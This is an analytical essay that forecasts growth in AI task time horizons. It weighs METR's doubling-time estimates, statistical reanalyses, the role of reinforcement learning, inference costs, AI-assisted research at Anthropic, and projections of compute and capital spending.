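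The longer series did not settle whether the doubling time had shortened. Without the short tasks, models since 2023 had a doubling time of 172 days, which was within the margin of error of the 207-day trend. But o3 lay above the long-run line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the trend since 2024 because it rested on seven frontier models. *METR Time Horizons*, the LessWrong post that forecasts a return to the seven-month rate, counts only six data points behind METR's first estimate of it. Kwa and colleagues recommended a formal change-point analysis, which tests whether two lines with different slopes describe a series better than one. Such a test has to account for people having chosen 2024 as the break date after looking at the chart.

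Models released since then have strengthened the case that the doubling time has shortened. On the new suite, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, just below the old suite's interval for the full series, which starts at 162 days. The comparison is imperfect because the full series includes the recent models, and the intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not from the small number of models.

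The timing of the growth also looks more like a jump in 2024 followed by somewhat slower growth than a steady acceleration. On the new suite, the horizon barely changed between the two GPT-4 versions of 2023. It then rose from about five minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a doubling time of 80 days. During the rest of 2025, the doubling time was about 113 to 120 days. This evidence is weak because GPT-4o's horizon is a rounded figure with an interval of 3 to 10 minutes, and because the contrast almost disappears on the old suite.

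Part of the break could come from measuring difficulty in human time. In 2024 the horizons of leading models passed through most of the range from two minutes to half an hour, and Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder across that range. Horizons may have lengthened quickly, then, without an unusually large improvement in ability. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the Epoch Capabilities Index, which does not depend on human task times, also shows faster growth from 2024. Reinforcement learning is a leading candidate for the cause. Growth may have accelerated again since. Infobae reports that METR dates Anthropic's recent speed-up from October 2025, measured on a benchmark index instead of time horizons.

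### Four curves through the same data

A break is one way to describe a line that bends upwards, but growth could also have been accelerating smoothly, in which case it should keep accelerating. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, compares several such descriptions.

Its author uses item response theory, a statistical method developed for exams. A student has an ability, and each question has a difficulty and a "discrimination", which measures how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. With AI models as the students and METR's tasks as the questions, the probability of success is

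p = σ(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))

A task's expected difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as difficult as a typical task almost five times as long. METR's method treats all tasks of the same length as equally difficult.

The author then lets ability follow one of four curves over time, with some random variation between models. A linear curve means a constant doubling time. A quadratic curve gives superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. With a power law, doubling times can either shorten or lengthen. A saturating curve levels off. The main analysis uses only results from METR's new suite, up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

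All four curves fit these results about equally well, both in predicting task outcomes left out of the fit and in the accuracy of their probabilities. On the linear curve, the doubling time is 4.3 months, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The forecasts then separate:

| Curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
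| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The reanalysis probably uses a longer month than the 167 working hours in Kwa and colleagues' forecast. At 4.3 months per doubling, the horizon doubles 7.7 times in the 33 months from December 2025 to September 2028. If the horizon reaches 167 hours in September 2028, leading models would have a horizon of under an hour at the end of 2025, which is far too short. If it instead reaches 730 hours, the length of a calendar month, they would start at about three and a half hours. If that reading is right, the linear curve reaches 167 hours about nine months before September 2028, around the end of 2027.

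The three rising curves differ by ten months on the one-month horizon and by more than two and a half years on the 125-year horizon. The saturating curve matters more for a fallback rate because it fits the past as well as the others do but predicts that growth will soon slow and then stop. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the data hardly changed the assumed distribution for that date.

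METR has always preferred the exponential. Kwa and colleagues found that it explained at least 96 per cent of the variation in their original series, while straight-line and hyperbolic growth fitted poorly. They thought extra parameters would overfit a dozen points. On its tracking page, METR rejects a logistic curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the early data can produce very different ceilings. The reanalysis supports the second reason, which makes any particular estimate of the ceiling unreliable but also means that the data cannot rule a ceiling out.

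Thomas Kwa, the METR paper's lead author, objected that the reanalysis had left out models from before 2023. He expected the more sharply curved options to fit the series since 2019 badly, and guessed that the linear curve and a power law with slight acceleration would fit best. The reanalysis's author merged METR's old and new data and refitted all four curves. The fits were again close, and their predictive scores were even closer than before, but models older than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, produced a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well.

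Kwa's objection therefore did not establish which curve was best, but the refit did add to the evidence for a break. The author thought two straight lines joined around the release of o1, in late 2024, would fit METR's older charts better than one, but did not fit them because the models took so long to run. This is the most useful comparison still missing, because none of the four curves has the kink that two joined lines would capture. The author defends leaving out the early models by arguing that they add little to a forecast. That is reasonable for predicting the next year, but estimating a fallback rate requires knowing how fast horizons grew before the break.

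In the reanalysis, the author also claims that METR overstates 80 per cent horizons by about a factor of ten. Kwa replied that the author had misdescribed METR's method, and the author conceded that point but not the size of the gap. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80 per cent horizons about twice as long as METR's, rather than a tenth as long. The disagreement affects the doubling time much less. In the author's linear model, the stricter definition of 80 per cent success delays the one-month horizon by 20 months but doesn't change the growth rate.

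### Choosing a rate from the series

An example from Kwa and colleagues shows why the doubling time matters more than the starting horizon in a long forecast. If o1's horizon of 39 minutes doubles every 218 days, it reaches one working month in 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon delays that by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long delays it by another 4.8 years.

The series gives a fairly secure long-run doubling time of six to seven and a half months, and growth was probably faster after 2024. The current doubling time is less certain, with estimates from three to four and a half months all reasonable, depending on the window and the suite. Judging whether the change of pace is lasting, a temporary boost or part of a continuing acceleration requires evidence from outside the series, above all about what caused the break.

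If the break is real, the seven-month trend averages slower growth before 2024 and faster growth after it, so an estimate of the earlier pace should exclude the later models. From GPT-2 to the two GPT-4 versions of 2023, the horizon doubled every 6.7 to 7.1 months using the old suite's values for GPT-4, and every 7.3 to 8.4 months using the new suite's values. Seven months is therefore a fair estimate of the pace before the break, though slightly too fast on the new suite.

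## Working out what drove the faster growth since 2024

A forecaster needs to know what caused the extra growth since 2024 before choosing a fallback rate. The forecast should include growth from lasting causes throughout, but growth from a one-time cause only until that cause ends.

The effect of a one-off boost ending is easiest to calculate in doublings per year. A seven-month doubling time gives 1.7 doublings a year, and a four-month one gives 3. If the boost caused the whole difference of 1.3, growth returns to 1.7 doublings a year when it ends. If the boost caused half, growth falls to about 2.4 doublings a year, or one doubling every five months.

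RL and inference scaling are the main candidate causes of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four capability measures and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. Developers use RL to train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. More RL and longer reasoning therefore arrived in the same models, which makes their effects hard to separate.

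Larger training runs are a less likely cause of the faster growth. Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, who worked on the International AI Safety Report, wrote in Transformer in 2025 that the gains from reasoning models had come "largely without the need for larger training runs".

AI-assisted research also came too late to explain the faster growth that began in 2024. METR measures Anthropic's speed-up since October 2025 against a baseline that starts in March 2024. If METR is right, this speed-up came on top of that faster growth.

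### The build-up of reinforcement learning

Toby Ord argues in detail that the gains from RL cannot continue at the same pace. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, against compute on a logarithmic scale. In one chart the compute goes into RL during training, and in the other it goes into answering the questions. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord reads each axis as covering roughly a hundredfold range.

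A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent, so the RL line is roughly half as steep. On a logarithmic scale, half the slope means twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Going from 20 to 80 per cent through RL would therefore take 10,000 times as much RL compute. In general, on Ord's reading,

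RL multiplier needed = (inference multiplier)²

It takes about 100x more RL compute to match the gain from 10x more inference compute, and 10x more RL compute gives only about the same gain as 3x more inference compute.

Ord checked this rule against later models. On OpenAI's training curve for o3, accuracy on a version of AIME rose from about 26 to 88 per cent over four tenfold increases in RL compute. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed roughly three times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to match o3. On two other benchmarks, o3 needed roughly three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker support because it fits the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, and OpenAI has not published how much GPT-5 had.

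RL looks even less efficient beside pretraining. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Ord draws on estimates that a hundredfold increase in training is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference. Matching an increase in inference through RL takes the square of that increase, so a step of that size through RL alone would take about a million times more RL compute. Ord thinks this is because RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining does. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token, while in RL it may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether its answer was right.

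RL was still good value for developers because they had started with so little of it. Ord estimated in October 2025 that they had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. By his own rule, that increase improves capabilities by roughly one GPT generation. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that RL already used as much compute as pretraining in that model. Further growth in RL becomes expensive from that point.

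Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point. In a later discussion, he expected them to have about one tenfold increase in RL compute left before it equalled pretraining compute. He thought another tenfold increase would then be feasible, because OpenAI had already used about ten times more pretraining compute for GPT-4.5. He therefore expected only a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He did not give a new doubling time, but roughly suggested that compute scaling would matter perhaps half as much as before, unless developers found a new way to use compute.

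Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts the 10,000x estimate, because it rests on slopes read from a few points on charts with unnumbered axes. Such slopes often depend on details that outsiders cannot see, and they also vary with the training method. Epoch cites a study in which one RL method improved performance more than twice as steeply as GRPO, a widely used alternative, although at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. If a better method doubled the slope in Ord's reading, RL compute would be as effective as inference compute, and going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 100x more RL compute instead of 10,000x.

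OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL while it made up a small part of the budget. Epoch expects developers have since become more efficient, largely by giving models better and more varied tasks. Developers have also put much of their effort into extending RL beyond mathematics and coding, so the curves for those two subjects may understate the gain.

Epoch's objections weaken Ord's estimate of how quickly returns diminish. Even so, developers can scale up RL without adding much to total training compute only until RL makes up most of that compute. A forecaster can therefore treat the increase in RL's share as a one-off and count better RL methods as algorithmic progress, which may continue. Nobody has measured how much each contributed to growth in the time horizon.

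Another boost might follow the one-off part of the faster growth. Bengio and colleagues see the arrival of reasoning models as a sign that developers have more techniques to discover, and consider continued improvement more likely than a plateau. RL itself took over when the scaling of pretraining had, in Ord's view, stalled. A series of temporary boosts can produce a steady trend if each begins before the previous one fades. But a forecaster needs some reason to assume that the next one will arrive in time, and there have been very few such transitions so far.

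### The cost of longer reasoning

Ord argues that most of the early gain from RL came indirectly, by teaching models to make good use of longer chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. In one comparison between an ordinary model and a reasoning model, RL improved performance somewhat when both wrote the same amount, and letting the reasoning model write about 30 times more improved it much further.

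This matters for a forecast because developers pay for training once but for inference with every answer. The first reasoning models needed only about 1 per cent more training compute, but writing 30 times more text multiplies the cost of each answer by about 30. Leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them. If longer time horizons kept requiring more inference per task, growth would slow when users would no longer pay for it. A benchmark that ignores costs might not reveal the problem until then.

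In reply, Epoch AI points out that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly, very roughly 5 to 10x a year. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by only about 3x in eight months, but at that pace it would fall by about 5x in a year.

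Developers can cut costs by training a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one, a technique called distillation, and by teaching models to reason more concisely. Better software and chips also reduce the cost of each token. In Epoch's illustration, if costs fall at the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

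The decline may be a little slower than it looks. Distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks, and Epoch notes that models below some size may be too small for general work however well developers train them.

Epoch's reply is also about abilities that AI systems already have, while a time horizon forecast is about the newest ones. The price of an old ability can fall every year even if each new model costs more to run on the hardest tasks it can do. Finding out whether rising costs produced the trend requires measuring the horizon with a limit on spending.

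Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that an AI system's spending on a task should be compared with what a person would charge for it, and Epoch AI accepts this point. Redwood Research has published a test that caps the system's spending on each task at a fraction of the human cost. Even with the cap at 1/32 of that cost, the time horizon doubled about every three months, hardly slower than without a cap. For example, a person charging $150 an hour would cost $1,200 for an eight-hour task, so the 1/32 cap would limit the AI system to $37.50.

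Ord concluded that METR's data gave moderate evidence that the hourly cost of frontier AI systems was "rising exponentially". The Redwood post argues that his method greatly overestimates this cost. It adds that if developers did spend more per task relative to human wages, the extra spending would lengthen horizons beyond the current trend.

Redwood's test is the more direct evidence on this question because it measures growth in the time horizon. If the trend hardly slows when spending is capped, a limit on spending relative to wages would remove little of the growth. However, a cap set as a fraction of the human cost rises with the length of the task, so when the horizon doubles, the cap for a task at that horizon doubles too. Longer tasks could therefore need more chips in total while still costing little compared with human labour, and a chip shortage could limit how many of these tasks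 companies run.

The move to longer reasoning also remains relevant despite the test. RL taught models to use a long chain of thought effectively, and they keep that gain within a tight budget. The gain is an effect of RL, so a forecaster who treats RL and inference scaling as separate one-off boosts risks subtracting it twice.

### AI-assisted research at Anthropic

The use of AI to develop better AI is one driver that might last. The most direct evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR's staff spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and records of spending on AI agents. They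 also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic staff.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement, a doubling with a range of 1.3 to 3, was a little more cautious and applies only to well-specified tasks. AP quotes METR's finding that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

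Such a ratio depends on where the analyst puts the break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, gives estimates that Anthropic made when it released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a ratio of 1.86) with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (a ratio of 4.28) with the break one model later, at Opus 4.6. The higher ratio comes almost entirely from one jump of about eight points in two months.

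The ratio has become more credible since then because it no longer depends on a single model. METR's analysis included three unreleased models whose training Anthropic completed between July and October 2026. Without the newest internal models, the estimate had been about 1.7. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the same rate. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends partly on models that outsiders cannot test.

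METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause. It attributed most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, but said other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. According to Infobae, METR roughly estimated AI's share at 80 per cent, with a great deal of uncertainty. If that share applies to the extra growth, AI use accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 added to the old rate of 1, and without it Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

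METR had not expected such a large effect. It reasoned that research usually brings diminishing returns and that progress depends on growing compute, so a marked acceleration would require some other input to grow very fast. AI labour is an obvious candidate. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3x for the year.

Outsiders cannot check most of the case. Anthropic's agreement with METR let it redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's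 research but thought it hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

METR also gave reasons why it might have overestimated the speed-up. AECI concentrates on tasks with easily verified answers, which suit RL best. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster. If the company's normal pace was a quarter higher than that baseline, for instance, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. But METR might instead have underestimated the speed-up, because some growth rates had risen further very recently and AECI had at times understated the growth in real-world impact.

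### Evidence from individual researchers and tasks

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than the benchmark index shows. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the estimate from a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally.

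A simple calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose staff work accounts for half the time needed to develop a better model, and waiting for experiments and training runs accounts for the other half. If staff become 12 times faster, the process takes

1/2 × 1/12 + 1/2 = 0.54

of its former time, so progress is about 1.85 times as fast. The even split is only an assumption. But with that split, even infinitely fast staff could do no more than double the pace, unless they needed fewer experiments or the company bought more compute to run them.

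Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR applied several standard economic models to this increase and found under every model that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive (Kwa, 2026). His result assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as before 2025. If AI systems write longer code for the same job, the gain is smaller. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

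Experiments with software developers outside the AI companies have found smaller effects. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 19 per cent slower (METR 2026). In a later study, AI reduced the time some of the same developers needed by an estimated 18 per cent, with an interval from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. For newly recruited developers, the estimated reduction was 4 per cent. The intervals for both groups include zero effect. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher among the developers and tasks that dropped out of the experiment.

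A METR survey from May 2026 found larger gains, but these were again people's own estimates. Respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026 (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had in mind its earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

AI systems have contributed much less when working alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR let six models try to improve on a highly optimised record, with up to $10,000 for each attempt. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster, respectively, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 produced no real improvement. People need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500,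 for each 1 per cent gain in speed.

METR estimated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which a person is more cost-effective than the model. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. On this evidence, AI systems could help with small improvements but could not carry out an extended programme of research.

This is consistent with METR's findings at Anthropic, where staff said AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. Anthropic also uses stronger models than those in the speedrun. Together, the two results suggest that much of the speed-up still depends on human researchers choosing and directing the work. METR saw some signs at Anthropic that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

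### Whether the speed-up will last

The speedup from using AI in research can last, unlike the growth in RL's share, which must eventually stop. Anthropic will keep access to its models, and better models should help more. If AI keeps research at about twice its earlier speed, a forecast should include a permanently higher growth rate. If each better model speeds up the development of the next, growth becomes superexponential.

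Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, considers the second possibility in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. In her reading, Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold requires overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI automation as a plausible cause. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

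In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models from July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

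One year of faster growth cannot show whether the acceleration is compounding, because a one-time increase in the research rate and the start of a continuing acceleration would produce similar scores over that year. METR found no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, data or compute that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

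METR ruled out *faster growth* in training compute as the cause of the acceleration since 2024, but training compute may still have been growing quickly throughout. The finding therefore doesn't show how fast Anthropic would have improved its models if compute growth had slowed, which is what we need to know to set a fallback rate. Slower compute growth could also have limited how much AI research assistants helped, because both the assistants and the experiments they suggest run on chips.

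### Spending and other inputs

Anthropic's use of AI grew alongside its spending and other inputs. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have argued that those inputs explain much of the gain. A richer company can hire more researchers, buy more data and run more experiments without increasing its training compute any faster. Its progress might speed up even if its AI systems didn't help.

Anthropic's revenue growth makes the argument plausible. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the company's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81x. He doubts that such growth can continue, and considers it an open question whether Anthropic can keep up its longer-term rate of about 10x a year once it earns most of the industry's revenue.

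The timing fits this explanation less well. Money takes a while to turn into trained staff and working data centres, so revenue from early 2026 can hardly explain a speed-up that began in October 2025, though it could explain some of the progress later in 2026. METR does list factors other than AI among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration, and gives other causes a large role in late 2025.

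METR had data on headcount and on which staff were responsible for which advances, so it was better placed than outsiders to separate AI use from other inputs. Its attribution is still a judgement about one company. AI use and spending also reinforce each other, because Anthropic needs money to run large numbers of AI agents and better models bring in more revenue. If spending explains most of the gain, the speed-up will fade when revenue and investment grow more slowly, but the faster rate could outlast the spending boom if AI use explains most of it and the company has enough compute for its agents and experiments.

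The table separates what each driver is likely to do from how well the evidence supports its role.

| Driver | One-off or lasting | Dependence on growing compute | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising share of RL in training compute | One-off | Low while the share is small, high once it is large | Strong that the cheap phase must end; moderate that it caused much of the 2024 break |
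| Better RL methods and tasks | Lasting, at an uncertain pace | Partial, because developers test methods in experiments | Moderate that methods have improved; weak on their effect on the time horizon |
| Higher inference spending relative to human wages | One-off | High | Weak as a cause of the trend, given Redwood Research's test with capped spending |
| AI-assisted research | Lasting, and may compound | Unknown; agents and experiments both need chips | Moderate for a speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025; weaker for AI's share of it |
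| Spending on staff, data and experiments | Lasting only while budgets grow | High for experiments, lower for staff and data | Weak; plausible, but METR's public evidence does not isolate it |

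## Projecting how far compute growth will slow

Several drivers of the recent trend depend on growing compute, so a forecaster has to estimate when that growth will slow and by how much. Published figures on compute cover four things that will not all slow at once: the money companies spend, the total compute they control, the part they use for R&D, and the largest training run.

### The latest growth rate of each series

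Capital spending, or capex, is the easiest series to follow because companies report it every quarter. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Each dollar also buys more compute over time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that AI chips have gained 1.49x a year in performance per dollar since 2023. So

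growth in compute bought = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

With spending up 1.84x, the result is about 2.7x. That is close to Epoch's own measurement of the computing power of chips sold, which has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023.

Those purchases add to the total stock of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI's stock grew faster, by about 4x a year, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips. Its data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch's older figure of 2.2x a year for OpenAI was based on the company's compute spending, which had risen from about $6 billion to $13 billion, so it left out the gain in performance per dollar.

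R&D compute is harder to observe, but Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, contains some rare data on it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026, up from at least $1.2 billion a year earlier. This spending rose almost fivefold, while total compute spending rose 3.8x. These figures may overstate the growth in compute because they are in dollars, and Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026.

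Training compute for the largest language models has grown by about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4x to 6x. This series has few recent data points. In July 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, which was then a year old and had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers can also choose smaller runs. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because extra reinforcement learning had come to improve a model more than the same amount of compute used for pretraining. Total development compute may not have fallen, because the new methods required more experiments.

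| Series | Latest growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Capex of four large US companies | 1.8x a year | to the third quarter of 2026 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5x a year | since 2024 |
| World stock of AI compute | about 3x | 2025 |
| OpenAI's total compute | about 4x a year | end of 2023 to end of 2025 |
| Anthropic's spending on R&D compute | about 5x | first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 |
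| Largest training runs | 5x a year | since 2020 |

### How training runs can grow faster than the compute behind them

Before a model's final training run, a developer spends compute on experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data and training models that it never releases, as Denain and Wu describe. This work took most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI. A developer can therefore enlarge the final run by shifting compute to it from this other work.

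Suppose the final run uses 10 per cent of a company's compute. If total compute grows 2.5x a year and the run grows 5x, the run's share doubles every year and reaches 80 per cent after three years. After that, the run can grow only about as fast as the total. The practical limit comes sooner, because by then the company would have given up most of its experiments. Growth also slows once developers stop lengthening their runs, falling from 5x to about 3.6x unless they add chips faster.

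R&D compute has much less room to grow through reallocation, because moving chips from experiments to training leaves the total unchanged. A developer could raise the total only by taking chips away from serving customers. Anthropic already devotes about two thirds of its compute spending to R&D, so even if it stopped serving customers altogether, its R&D compute would rise by only half, which is three or four months of growth at 4x a year.

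The leading developers can also take a larger share of the world's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of it at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if world capex more than doubled every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

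### The lead-time model

Epoch AI's lead-time argument from 2025 assumes that investors will pay for expansion in stages, checking what each stage earns before they fund the next. How long a stage takes depends on its size:

| What the expansion requires | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
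| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

From the first row to the last, investment grows about 10,000-fold and the lead time rises by four to five years, which gives Epoch's figure of about a year per tenfold increase.

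If the wait happened only once, the trillion-dollar cluster that Epoch's simple extrapolation places around 2030 would slip by about two years. Epoch's estimate of 2035 comes from adding the longer wait to every later expansion. A short calculation shows how this works. OpenAI starts with $15 billion of compute in mid-2025 and initially needs a year to multiply it by 2.2. If S is the current stock and S₀ the starting one, then

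years for the next 2.2x = 1 + log10(S/S₀)

The first step takes one year and the next four take 1.3, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.4 years. The stock reaches a trillion dollars after about nine years, compared with a little over five without the delays, which is close to Epoch's date. In this calculation, the growth rate has halved by about 2029, when the stock reaches $150 billion, because each step then takes two years instead of one.

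Epoch expects a slowdown but is less sure of its size. It also considers an increase of only four months per tenfold expansion plausible, which would bring the trillion-dollar cluster forward to early 2032 in the same calculation. xAI built its Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could finance a crash programme. Investors might also learn to predict returns from benchmarks instead of waiting for sales. The slowdown could also be larger, because the model leaves out some possible bottlenecks, including the time needed to train enough construction workers.

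So far, events have moved faster than the model projected. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch's 2025 article used Meta's Hyperion data centre as an example of a four-to-five-year project that would open in late 2029 or 2030. In its November 2026 figures, Epoch projects that Hyperion will run the equivalent of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of today's largest data centre. Epoch also estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 2.1 years to build, near the short end of the 2025 estimate.

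Investors also haven't always waited for returns. Anthropic has signed contracts for roughly $800 billion of compute, running as late as 2036. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts would cost $103 billion a year on average, more than twice the company's annualised revenue in the second quarter of 2026. But OpenAI and Anthropic are only now reaching a scale that requires many new chip factories, where Epoch's longest lead times apply. The early evidence is therefore stronger against a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 than against one at the end of the decade.

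### What spending plans imply for compute

The four largest American spenders raised their combined plans for 2026 from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. The Financial Times had put their 2025 total at about $410 billion. For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars that year, about 37 per cent more than in 2026. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans a much steeper rise, from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

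OpenAI's projected compute spending through 2030 also rose during 2026, from about $600 billion to $856 billion, according to press reports. If the larger sum covers 2026 to 2030 and spending starts at $50 billion in 2026, it grows by an average of about 1.65x a year. Multiplying by 1.49 for better chips gives compute growth of about 2.5x a year, still much slower than the recent 4x.

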